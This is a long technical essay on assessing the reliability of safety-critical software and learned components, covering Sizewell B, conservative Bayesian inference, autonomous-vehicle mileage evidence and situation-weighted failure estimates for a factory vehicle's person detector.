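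The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, included a well-known discount of this kind. The reactor's computer-based primary protection system was backed up by a simpler, hardwired secondary system. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a record of parliamentary answers, the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the primary system's software being used until the operator made an acceptable safety case.

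The reactor needed the two systems together to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Littlewood recounts that the original plan required 1 in 10,000 from the software and 1 in 1,000 from the secondary system. Experts could not agree that the evidence from the software's production, testing and analysis supported 1 in 10,000 with enough confidence. A review then found that the secondary system could support a stronger claim than planned. The regulator accepted 1 in 1,000 for the software, and the secondary system took the 1 in 10,000 requirement. Bishop and colleagues note that the full argument also took account of which emergencies each system covered and how often they would arise.

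The discount was acceptable only because another system could make up the difference. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the systems fail independently. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, the justification for Sizewell B depends on the secondary system being simple hardware. The guide treats independence between two complex computer systems as an open question. A factory that discounted its camera detector and relied on a second learned detector to make up the difference would face the same question.

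At one stage, people involved with Sizewell B seem to have reasoned that because they were fairly confident in a chance of failure of 1 in 10,000, they could claim 1 in 1,000 and treat it as true. Under the worst-case bound, that step requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure. Nobody could say clearly how confident the regulator was. Littlewood asked what happens to the other 10% if a regulator is 90% confident. With 90% confidence in 1 in 10,000, the bound would support a claim of only about 1 in 10. Engineers later ran realistic statistical tests on the software, and the results supported 1 in 1,000 with high confidence, but by then the reactor already had its licence.

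British nuclear guidance restricts how low a failure probability an operator can claim when the supporting case is weak. The 2008 guide normally allowed a claim of 1 in 100 for a system built with SIL 2 methods, the weakest figure in the SIL 2 band. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) keeps 1 in 100 as the starting point and allows a claim as low as 1 in 1,000 if the operator makes a stronger case. ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the lowest claim currently justifiable for a single computer-based safety system. Without a robust justification, the lowest claim it allows is about 3 in 10.

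ONR generally expects 95% to 99% confidence in these claims, which is much less than the worst-case bound would require. Even with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is at most 1 in 10,000, the bound guarantees only about 1 in 99. An engineer who enters 1 in 10,000 into a plant's risk calculation is therefore assuming that, if the claim is wrong, the true figure will not be far worse.

Engineers typically use best estimates at 50% confidence in risk models of the whole plant, which can understate the risk that comes from doubt. In the wider log-normal example, the estimate at 50% confidence is about 0.0067, while the chance of failure on the next demand is 0.01.

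### The chain-of-confidence formula

An assessor who has some idea of what happens when an argument is wrong does not have to assume certain failure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for this, which they call chain of confidence:

overall risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument unsound) × risk if unsound

They cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guide, *Dependability Assessment of Software for Safety Instrumentation and Control Systems*, for this kind of reasoning.

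Suppose the factory's assessor is 95% confident in the safety argument. If the argument is sound, the detector fails once in 10,000 demands. If it is unsound, the detector fails once in 100. The overall chance of failure per demand is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595. This is about six times the figure in the safety case, and the 5% doubt accounts for 84% of it.

The formula also helps a team decide what to work on. Making the detector ten times more reliable in the case where the argument is sound would reduce the overall risk only to about 0.0005, while raising confidence in the argument to 99% would reduce it to about 0.0002. The team should therefore spend its time on the argument here, though most teams would find it more natural to improve the detector.

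The worst-case bound uses the same formula but sets the risk if the argument is unsound to 1. With 95% confidence and a claim of 1 in 10,000, this gives about 0.05, compared with 0.0006 when that risk is set to 0.01, so the choice of value matters a great deal. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the value as the risk without the argument. It needs its own evidence, preferably evidence that would still be valid given whatever made the argument fail. For example, if the argument fails because the detector cannot detect anything in steam, daytime results cannot provide that evidence.

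Bloomfield and Rushby also restrict when an assessor may use numbers like these. In their method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers check that the argument is logically sound and deal with every specific reason to doubt it before they estimate how much doubt remains. An assessor could not use a 5% allowance for doubt to justify an untested claim that the detector works in steam, because the claim would already have failed the logical review.

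*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of a highly capable AI model for cyberattacks. One claim is that the developer would take a dangerous function out of service within a week. As Bloomfield and Rushby retell it, confidence was 48% that the developer would detect a new kind of attack in time, 81% that it would then revise the safety case in time, and 56% that it would then take the system offline in time. All three have to happen, so confidence in the claim is about 22%. With confidence that low, the second term dominates, and the overall risk depends mostly on how dangerous the function would be if it stayed in service.

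Some safety researchers distrust such numbers because they look more precise than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this false precision can be dangerous. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious worries about the space shuttle's rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated how much was unknown. The managers had paid too little attention to the formula's second term. Words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways, which contributed to its failure.

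### As confident as reasonably practicable

Under British safety regulation, risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means operators must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. After Sizewell B received its licence, an official study group on computers in safety-critical systems discussed a companion principle, that assessors should be as confident as reasonably practicable (ACARP) that a system meets its target.

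Under this principle, a team should keep gathering evidence as long as the extra confidence is worth the effort, even if the system already seems good enough. The factory's developers could not skip the tests in steam just because the daytime results looked excellent, since a few nights of testing are a small burden compared with a death. But they would not have to run millions of tests to remove a trivial doubt.

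Bishop and colleagues reported in 2011 that nobody had formally adopted the proposal, but nuclear guidance includes similar ideas. ONR's 2008 guide called for the highest confidence that was reasonably practicable in complex systems whose failure could release very large amounts of radioactive material. Under the 2023 edition, operators should justify their confidence in a computer-based system and explain why further measures would not be reasonably practicable. The operator therefore has to explain why it stopped collecting evidence.

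Bloomfield and colleagues treat being "as confident as reasonably practicable" (ACARP) as part of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In their model, an expert's belief about the failure rate is skewed, so greater confidence lowers the mean of that belief even if the most likely value stays the same. Collecting evidence that raises confidence therefore reduces the risk figure, even though the system stays the same.

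New evidence can lower the estimated probability of failure on demand (pfd), but an honest test can also raise it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the detector has a pfd of 0.001 and a 20% chance that it has a pfd of 0.1. The average is 0.0208. A test that perfectly separates the two cases has an 80% chance of lowering the estimate to 0.001 and a 20% chance of raising it to 0.1, so the average is still 0.0208. The test makes people safer only if the factory fixes or withdraws the detector after a bad result. That is a good reason to test before release, when it is easier to act on the results.

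### Is the worst case too harsh?

The bound is hard to satisfy when the target is small. To support a pfd of 1 in 100,000, an expert would need more than 99.999% confidence in an even stronger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues call this reasoning "unforgiving" and doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did. When the bound rests on prior beliefs alone, Bishop and colleagues describe it as "too conservative to have practical usefulness". They find it more useful once the expert updates those beliefs with a record of failure-free operation.

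For most learned components, the expert's doubt will be far larger than the target, so the bound will be about equal to the doubt. If two detectors both have 5% doubt, both get a bound of about 1 in 20, which gives a manager little help in choosing between them even if one is much better in every tested condition.

Much of the harshness comes from assuming that a wrong claim means certain failure. Bloomfield and colleagues mention an alternative for experts who are sure that their claim is not wrong by more than a factor of 100, though they warn that this is harder to defend. An expert who claims a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, and is sure that the truth is no worse than 1 in 100, needs only about 91% confidence to support a figure of 1 in 1,000, compared with 99.91% if a wrong claim means certain failure. The same 91% supports 1 in 100,000 from a claim of 1 in a million, provided the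 expert is sure that the truth is no worse than 1 in 10,000.

The factory might be able to justify a limit like this from its own traffic. If only 1 encounter in 100 happens in steam or low light, a detector that misses everyone in those conditions still has a pfd of about 1 in 100, as long as it works well the rest of the time. The assessor would need reliable records of when and where people cross the vehicle's path, and good reason to trust the daytime figure. Both are much easier to check than a bare claim of 99.91% confidence.

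The bound can also mislead engineers who treat it as a constant failure rate, and Bishop and colleagues warn against using it this way to calculate the chance of surviving many demands. Their expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000, which gives a bound of about 0.0105. If the detector failed at that rate, independently each time, the chance of at least one failure in 100 encounters would be about 65%. But the expert's doubt is about whether this detector is good or bad, which does not change from one encounter to the next. Given what the expert believes, the chance is at most about 6%.

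The expected number of failures is still about one in the worst case, because a detector that always fails would fail all 100 times. A factory that stopped the vehicle after the first failure would avoid nearly all of the others, although that first failure could still kill someone.

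## Combining operating data with expert judgement

Operating a detector without failures can reduce an expert's doubt about it. For the expert who was 99% confident that a detector's pfd (probability of failure on demand) was below 1 in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure was about 1 in 95. Bishop and colleagues calculate that after only 50 demands without a failure, the worst case falls to about 1 in 1,750. The first figure was so high because it allowed for a detector that always fails, which even one successful demand rules out.

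### What a clean record shows on its own

Suppose the factory tests its detector in *n* realistic encounters and it never misses anyone. If the true pfd were 0.001, the chance of such a run would be 0.999^*n*. That chance drops below 5% at 2,995 encounters, so a run of that length supports a pfd of 0.001 or lower at 95% confidence. Reaching 99% confidence takes 4,603 encounters without a miss. A target ten times stricter needs about ten times as many.

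Statisticians read these figures in two ways. On the classical reading, 99% confidence means that a detector with a pfd worse than 1 in 1,000 had at most a 1% chance of passing the test. Only the Bayesian reading gives the probability that the detector is good, and it needs a prior, which is what the assessor believes about the pfd before counting the data. Littlewood's figure of 4,602 failure-free tests for 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or better assumes a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

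The uniform prior is a strange assumption, though this is easy to overlook because the two methods agree almost exactly. Someone who held it would believe there is a 50% chance that the detector misses more than half of the people it encounters.

Both readings also require that the tests match the operational profile, that outcomes are independent, and that somebody notices every miss. If 1 in 100 real encounters happens in steam, a run of 4,603 test encounters should include about 46 in steam.

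### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some industries require a failure probability far below 1 in 1,000. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

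Fixing faults along the way does not solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 16 days. This exception helps little with the factory's detector, because a staged encounter with a person or a dummy takes about as long as a real one.

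Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a rule about failure-free running. An observer who knows only that a program has run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run for as long again. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours without failure. Testing also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

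According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied having set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone can claim, though readers often credit them with one. How much can be claimed depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford. Faster computers now allow much longer simulated tests, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and the automatic check of each result is right.

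Testing can readily show whether the factory meets its target of 1 in 1,000. The remaining questions are whether other evidence can reduce the number of tests, and whether missing evidence should increase it.

### One belief and the worst prior that fits it

Littlewood and Strigini accepted that an observer who starts with a strong, justified belief that a system is reliable needs less testing. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which few experts can give. If they guess, and the data contain few or no failures, the guesses can determine the result.

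Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the expert. Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) derived the version that applies here in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Before the test, the expert states only a confidence *t* that the pfd is at most *e*. The safety case needs a weaker claim, that the pfd is at most *p*. As in the worst-case bound, the method uses the least favourable prior that fits the expert's statement. Here, that is the prior that gives the least confidence in the weaker claim after *n* demands without a failure.

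- The share *t* belongs somewhere between 0 and *e*. The worst place is *e* itself, because a clean run is less likely there than at any lower value, so the run does least to favour this share.
- The remaining 1 − *t* belongs somewhere above *e*. The worst place is just above *p*. There the claim is false, but only just, so a clean run is as likely as it can be for a detector that fails the requirement.

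Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the expert's belief and the data allow:

confidence that pfd ≤ *p* = *t*(1 − *e*)^*n* / [*t*(1 − *e*)^*n* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose the factory's expert is 90% confident that the detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 10,000, and the safety case needs 99% confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The detector then handles 2,663 demands without a failure. The chance of this is 76.6% if the pfd is 1 in 10,000, and 7.0% if it is just above 1 in 1,000. Weighting these chances by the expert's 90% confidence and the remaining 10% gives 0.9 × 0.766 = 0.690 and 0.1 × 0.070 = 0.007. The first is 99% of the total, so the detector meets the requirement.

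| Expert's prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean demands for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | Clean demands for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 2,663 |
| 80% | 1,731 | 3,564 |
| 70% | 2,329 | 4,162 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 5,103 |
| 10% | 5,710 | 7,543 |

If an expert's confidence is below about 61%, the conservative method requires more demands than the 4,603 required by the classical method. Weak support from an expert can therefore look worse than no expert. This is because the classical method doesn't account for how likely the detector was to be bad before testing, while the conservative method places all of the expert's doubt where testing has most trouble removing it.

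The amount of testing needed also depends on *e*. If the expert will commit only to 1 in 2,000, again with 90% confidence, the factory needs 4,793 clean demands instead of 2,663. No amount of testing will support a claim stronger than *e*, because the expert has given no reason to believe one.

### The price of a missing artifact

The formula can be used to calculate how much extra testing a gap in the evidence requires. Suppose the expert would be 90% confident with a full record of the training data but is only 70% confident with the factory's incomplete one. The factory then needs 4,162 clean demands instead of 2,663. If it can stage 200 encounters a night, the missing records add more than a week of nightly testing.

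The team can then compare the cost of those nights with the cost of repairing the record.

The missing tests in steam mainly invalidate *n* rather than lower *t*, because demands from daylight alone are not a representative sample of the detector's real work. The factory can't make up for those missing tests with another 1,500 encounters in good light.

The expert also has to justify *t*. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest first looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and finding what fraction turned out to be as good as their developers hoped. Simulations and checks on simple safety subsystems can then raise or lower that figure. The expert must not count the same tests in both *t* and *n*.

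A development method's track record rarely justifies a high *t*. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that had succeeded in all *n* earlier projects. Someone with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, the factory's supplier would need eight earlier detectors, all built the same way and all known to be better than 1 in 10,000. Few suppliers of learned components have such a record, and establishing it would have taken far more operating data than the factory hopes to avoid collecting.

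### Conservative about what?

The worst prior depends on what the assessor wants to calculate. The one above is worst for calculating confidence that the pfd is below a limit, but calculating the chance of failure on the next demand requires a different one. Using the wrong prior produces optimistic answers.

For example, the expert has 90% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000, and the detector handles 50 demands without a failure. An engineer who reuses the prior from the last calculation, which places the remaining 10% doubt at a pfd just above 1 in 1,000, gets an average pfd of about 0.00019. The true worst case places that doubt at about 1 in 50, which is high enough to do real harm, though a detector that bad would still handle 50 demands without a failure fairly often. The average is then about 0.00088, nearly five times as high. Zhao and colleagues warn about this error because the engineer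 who makes it believes the result is cautious.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) solved a more general version, in which the expert can divide the possible pfds into any number of ranges and give each a probability. They looked for the lowest chance that the software will handle its next *m* demands without failing.

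Salako and Muhammad's comparison with the uniform prior shows how much that prior assumes. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the prior assigns to three ranges of pfd: below one in a million, between that and a second boundary, and above the second boundary. The number of clean demands needed rose to between about 39,000 and 47,000, depending on where they put the second boundary. For longer periods of future use, the top figure rose to about 52,000. Roughly ten times as many demands are needed because they replace the uniform prior's detailed assumptions about how probability is spread within each range.

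The numbers in the factory example are much smaller because the factory's expert began with 90% confidence in a very low pfd, while the uniform prior gives the same claim a probability of 1 in 10,000. Conservative inference reduces the testing needed only when assessors already have good reasons to expect a good system.

### What road mileage can support

The best-known application was to autonomous vehicles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used the classical method to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers.

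Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation in 2019 for a company that aimed to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor was already 90% confident that it had succeeded, 69 million fatality-free miles were enough. With only 10% confidence, the requirement rose to 476 million. They thought that a company might justify 90% confidence if simple, conventionally verified safety systems backed up the learned ones, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop.

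When Zhao and colleagues wrote about this again in 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles and was driving more each year. The table applies both methods to that distance and to two larger ones, assuming no fatalities. Each entry is the lowest fatality rate the record supports at 95% confidence, as a multiple of the 2013 rate for human drivers.

| Fatality-free miles | Classical method | Conservative, 90% prior confidence | Conservative, 10% prior confidence |
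|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14 times | 3.4 times | 24 times |
| 100 million | 2.7 times | 0.7 times | 4.7 times |
| 500 million | 0.55 times | 0.15 times | 0.95 times |

At 20 million miles, even the optimistic expert could not claim that the cars were as safe as human drivers. At 100 million, the conclusion depends on which expert's judgement is used, and a regulator who distrusts the company's 90% would reject the claim. At 500 million, all three calculations support it.

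Real mileage is weaker evidence than the table implies. Companies update their software and enter new cities, so a fleet's total mileage covers many slightly different systems. In road tests, human drivers also took over from the car at times, so a clean record is partly due to them.

Less strict safety targets are much easier to demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues also considered vehicles for industrial sites, with a required failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per mile. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 needed fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles, while the classical method needed two to three times as many.

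### After a failure

A single failure sharply increases the amount of operating data needed. The worst case now puts the expert's favourable share *t* at the lowest pfd the expert considers possible, rather than at *e*, because a failure is least likely there and so counts most heavily against the belief that the detector is good. The expert therefore has to state this lower limit as well as a target.

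Suppose the factory's expert is 90% confident that the detector's pfd is 1 in 10,000 or better, and is sure that no camera detector has a pfd below 1 in a million. To reach 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or better, the factory needs 2,663 demands if the detector never fails during the test, and about 9,300 in total if it fails once. If the expert gives no lower limit, no amount of testing will be enough after a failure, because all of the expert's favourable belief could have been in a perfect detector, which the failure has ruled out.

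The same thing happens on the road. With a floor of one fatality in 10^15 miles, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many miles the company would need, after 43 deaths, to show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers. The classical method required about 5 billion miles and the conservative one about 79 billion.

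What the factory records about each failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. They compared an assessor who knows only how many failures occurred with one who also knows their type. If there are no failures, both need the same number of clean results. After one failure, the assessor who doesn't know its type can regain the lost confidence far too easily.

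An expert may have a floor for all failures together but none for each type. A good monitor's only failures might then be false alarms. Under that assumption, a monitor that misses a danger cannot be good, so if the log shows a missed danger, the lowest justifiable confidence drops to zero and stays there. A log that records only "one failure", without its type, doesn't reveal this contradiction. With a floor for each type, confidence can recover, but slowly. In one example, recovery took about 10 trillion further classifications, roughly a thousand times the number estimated from the less detailed log.

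The factory should therefore record whether its vehicle failed to stop for a person or stopped when nobody was there. If the old logs don't distinguish the two, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split of the failures and using the lowest result. They assume the failures are labelled correctly, which is hard to guarantee for false alarms because once the vehicle has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

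### Two-legged arguments

Conservative inference combines two kinds of evidence in one calculation. Safety engineers also combine them by building two separate arguments, called legs, for the same claim. One leg usually rests on testing and the other on analysis, such as a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In Sizewell B's safety case, the argument for the protection software had two legs.

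Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, calculated how much a second leg can add. In their example, the test results give 90% confidence in the claim if the test was realistic, and the assessor is 90% sure that it was. If we treat the claim as false whenever the test was unrealistic, the testing leg alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. The proof leg gives certainty if the specification captures what the system needs to do. The assessor is 90% sure that it does, so the proof leg alone gives 90% confidence.

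With both legs, the claim can be false only if the specification is wrong and the test either was realistic but gave misleading results or was unrealistic. If the two assumptions fail independently, the doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019, and confidence rises to 98.1%.

This result depends heavily on the two assumptions being independent. The same formula gives 94.5% if the chance that both are false is 5% instead of 1%. If they always fail together, it gives 90%, so the testing leg adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some dependence in practice. If the tests were unrealistic, for example, the team misunderstood how people use the system, and the same misunderstanding may have shaped the specification.

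The factory could easily make this mistake. Suppose one engineer lists the situations in which people cross the vehicle's path, and the team uses that list both to review the training images and to plan the tests. If the list omits cleaners who kneel beside the machines, neither the image review nor the tests will cover them. If a second engineer planned the tests from video of the factory floor, the two legs of the argument would be more independent, though both engineers might still overlook something that happens only once a year.

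A learned detector also lacks a strong analysis leg, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like. The factory could get a stronger leg from a simple laser scanner with its own brake circuit, because an engineer can check all of its logic. That leg would support a claim about the vehicle, not about the detector.

One leg of the argument can also undermine another. If a proof rules out a kind of fault and a test then finds one, the proof leg is worthless and the testing leg must support the claim alone. The test results may still be sufficient. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that, by the classical method, one failure alongside 6,635 failure-free demands supports a claimed probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

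### When tests are not independent

All of these calculations treat each demand as independent, and critics have good reason to object. When a vehicle meets ten people during one hour of steam, the encounters are not ten independent tests, because a detector that copes with the first person will probably cope with the rest. Software can also carry a corrupted internal state from one demand to the next, so one failure makes another more likely.

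The effect can be large. Suppose the factory's encounters come in groups of ten, and the detector handles every encounter in a group the same way. Then 4,603 clean encounters amount to only 460 independent tests and support a pfd of 1 in 100 at 99% confidence, instead of 1 in 1,000. Real encounters are unlikely to be so closely linked, but few factories could say how strong the link is.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) replaces the assumption of independence with a model in which the chance of failure can depend on whether the last demand failed. The expert states how confident they are that the tests are independent, and the method again finds the worst prior that fits. In some cases, a record with no failures supports less confidence than one with a few. A long run without failures may mean that the detector is good, or that failures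 come in bunches and the test happened to fall between them. A few scattered failures make the second explanation less likely.

Salako and Zhao also found that if an expert's confidence before the test is below a certain level, more clean results eventually reduce it. In 2026, Salako and Muhammad saw the same pattern for any expert with some doubt about independence. Worst-case confidence first rose with the number of clean results and then fell towards zero.

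Testing is still useful. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence sometimes gives conservative answers anyway. In the 2026 calculations, the simple formula stayed close to the cautious one for longer when the expert was nearly certain of both independence and the detector. An assessor can therefore run both calculations and see whether the decision changes. The factory can also make its tests more independent by spreading them over many nights, changing the people and the lighting between encounters, and restarting the software each time. With these changes, 2,000 encounters may provide better evidence than 10,000 from one busy corridor.

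### When the software changes

Another objection is that the detector may be changed after it passes the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can do any amount of harm, so a clean record from before a change proves nothing by itself about how the detector will perform afterwards.

After a team fixes a fault found in testing, it can keep the failure in the record or start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. A team that restarted the count after every fix could keep testing until it passed by luck.

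Zhao and colleagues offered a way to carry evidence over from one version to the next. An expert gives a probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. If the expert is certain, every mile the old version drove counts toward the new version. If the old version has driven the required 69 million miles and the expert is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million. At 80%, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The same figures apply if the software stays the same but the cars move to a new city.

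In the factory example, the developers might retrain the detector with better images of steam after it has passed its 2,663 demands. If the expert is 99% sure that retraining did no harm, the new version needs about 1,000 clean demands of its own. At 80%, it needs about 4,050. Testing the new version from scratch would then take fewer demands, provided the expert can still defend 90% confidence in it directly, because a belief that it is probably no worse than the old version is weaker than a belief that it is very good.

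A long failure-free record for the old version can even count against the new one. The record makes it more likely that the old version was nearly perfect, and an expert who is unsure about the update has to allow that a nearly perfect detector may have a poor successor. Beyond a certain point, more failure-free miles with the old version increase the number of miles the new one needs. The factory would then learn more by running the retrained detector, even for an hour, than by running the old one for another year.

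## Estimating a learned component's failure rate where test data are thin

Clean test runs in daylight cannot give a failure rate for the whole factory if nobody has run the detector in steam, but they are still good evidence about its failure rate in daylight. An assessor can use them by estimating a failure rate for each kind of situation and then averaging the rates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

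### Why accuracy is not a failure rate

A detector can be very accurate and still have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1. Suppose one camera image in 100 shows a person in the vehicle's path. A detector that never reports anyone would classify 99% of the images correctly but miss every person, so it would fail on every demand.

Accuracy also counts harmless errors, such as when the vehicle brakes for a shadow and the factory loses a few seconds. Salako and Muhammad describe a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers, which is an error rate of 1 in 12,500. But if only 1,000 of those decisions involved a real danger, the monitor missed 1 danger in 500.

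Test sets rarely contain the same mix of cases as real use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks four questions of the first kind for every one of the second could expect about 84% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix could expect about 62%.

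Errors also cluster, so a large number of tests may provide little information. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, had three AI models read web pages listing the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. All seven of one model's failures came from the same chemical. The upper bound on the best model's estimated failure rate was about 0.04 when the team treated every run as independent, but about 0.34 when they counted each chemical once.

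Misses in successive images are more dangerous than scattered ones, but an average miss rate doesn't distinguish the two. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) suggests that safety requirements may need to limit successive errors as well as the average error rate.

### The factory vehicle, situation by situation

The situation-by-situation estimate is a weighted sum:

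pfd = (share of demands in situation 1 × failure probability in situation 1) + the same product for every other situation

The shares come from the operational profile, so the mix of tests doesn't have to match it. The factory can run half of its tests in steam, even though steam is rare, as long as it then weights those results by steam's share in the profile.

Suppose the factory divides its encounters into three situations. Its evidence supports an upper bound on the detector's failure probability in the first two, but it has no data for the third. The table compares two assumptions about the third situation: that the detector always fails, or that its failure probability is at most 0.1, an upper bound given by an expert.

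| Situation | Share of encounters | Failure bound | Contribution if untested means certain failure | Contribution with the expert's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, clear view | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Daylight, person partly hidden | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.00009 |
| Steam or low light | 0.01 | No data | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.00 | | about 0.0102 | about 0.0012 |

If the factory assumes that failure is certain, 98% of the estimated risk comes from 1% of the encounters. Further improvement in daylight would barely lower the total, because even a perfect daylight record would leave it at 0.01.

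Using the expert's bound makes the total almost nine times lower, so the bound needs its own justification. Trials of the same detector in another plant with similar steam might provide it.

Even with the expert's bound, the total is slightly above the target of 0.001. To meet the target, the factory needs a bound of 0.082 in steam and low light. By the classical method, 54 clean encounters in those conditions would support that bound at 99% confidence. The factory can stage 200 encounters a night, so this would take about a quarter of a night.

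The factory could also restrict the vehicle's use. Suppose a sensor stops the vehicle in 95% of the encounters that would otherwise happen in steam or low light. The overall pfd would then be about 0.0007, even if the detector failed in all of the remaining 5%.

This works only because the evidence for the common situations is strong. Showing a bound of 0.0001 in clear daylight at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 encounters without a failure, unless conservative Bayesian inference and a well-supported expert belief can reduce the number. If the factory could show only 0.001 in the two daylight situations, they would use up 0.00099 of the permitted 0.001, and the detector would have to meet the same 0.001 bound in steam.

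The bounds are also uncertain. If each of three bounds holds with 99% confidence, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 97%. An assessor who treats any broken bound as certain failure would then get a total failure probability above 0.03. Dividing use into situations shows where evidence is missing, but the existing evidence is still uncertain.

### Dividing the inputs into thousands of cells

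A detector's performance can vary a lot within a broad situation such as "daylight". In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the same weighted sum to much smaller divisions. In their simplest example, a model sorts points on a square into two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each small enough that every point in it should have the same correct label. They tested the model on random points in each cell to measure how often it was wrong, and used the collected data to estimate how often inputs would fall there.

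The cells are so small that many contain no data, so nobody knows the correct label. For these cells, Dong and colleagues treated the label that the model gave most often as correct and counted only its other labels as errors. This assumes that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They were much stricter with cells whose data had conflicting labels, scoring these as certain failure.

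The voting rule is dangerous for safety work because it gives a perfect score to a model that makes the same mistake throughout an empty cell. In the factory, a detector that always misses people in steam would report a clear aisle every time, and that agreement would give it a perfect score.

In Dong and colleagues' simplest example, the model got 1.8% of the test points wrong, but the weighted estimate was only 0.49%. The figures were 8% and 0.83% on a second dataset with sparse data, and 0.79% and 0.52% on a third with dense data. They attribute such low estimates to models that give stable answers when an input changes slightly. But the method assumes that the data represent real use, in which case the test error is already a fair estimate of the failure rate. The gap was widest where the data were sparsest, so the voting rule may be hiding errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that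 the rule fails where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such cells.

Photographs have too many possible cells to check, so the team compressed the images into a few features and tested a random sample of small regions. They tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle and on a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs.

### Subjective logic and the base rate

Scoring an untested situation as certain failure makes it indistinguishable from one in which the detector failed every test. Subjective logic separates the two by representing an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, the part that no evidence has settled. An opinion also includes a fourth number, the base rate, which Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* describes as the belief held before there is any evidence.

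The opinion comes from a count of successes *r* and failures *s*, and a prior weight *W*, which is usually 2:

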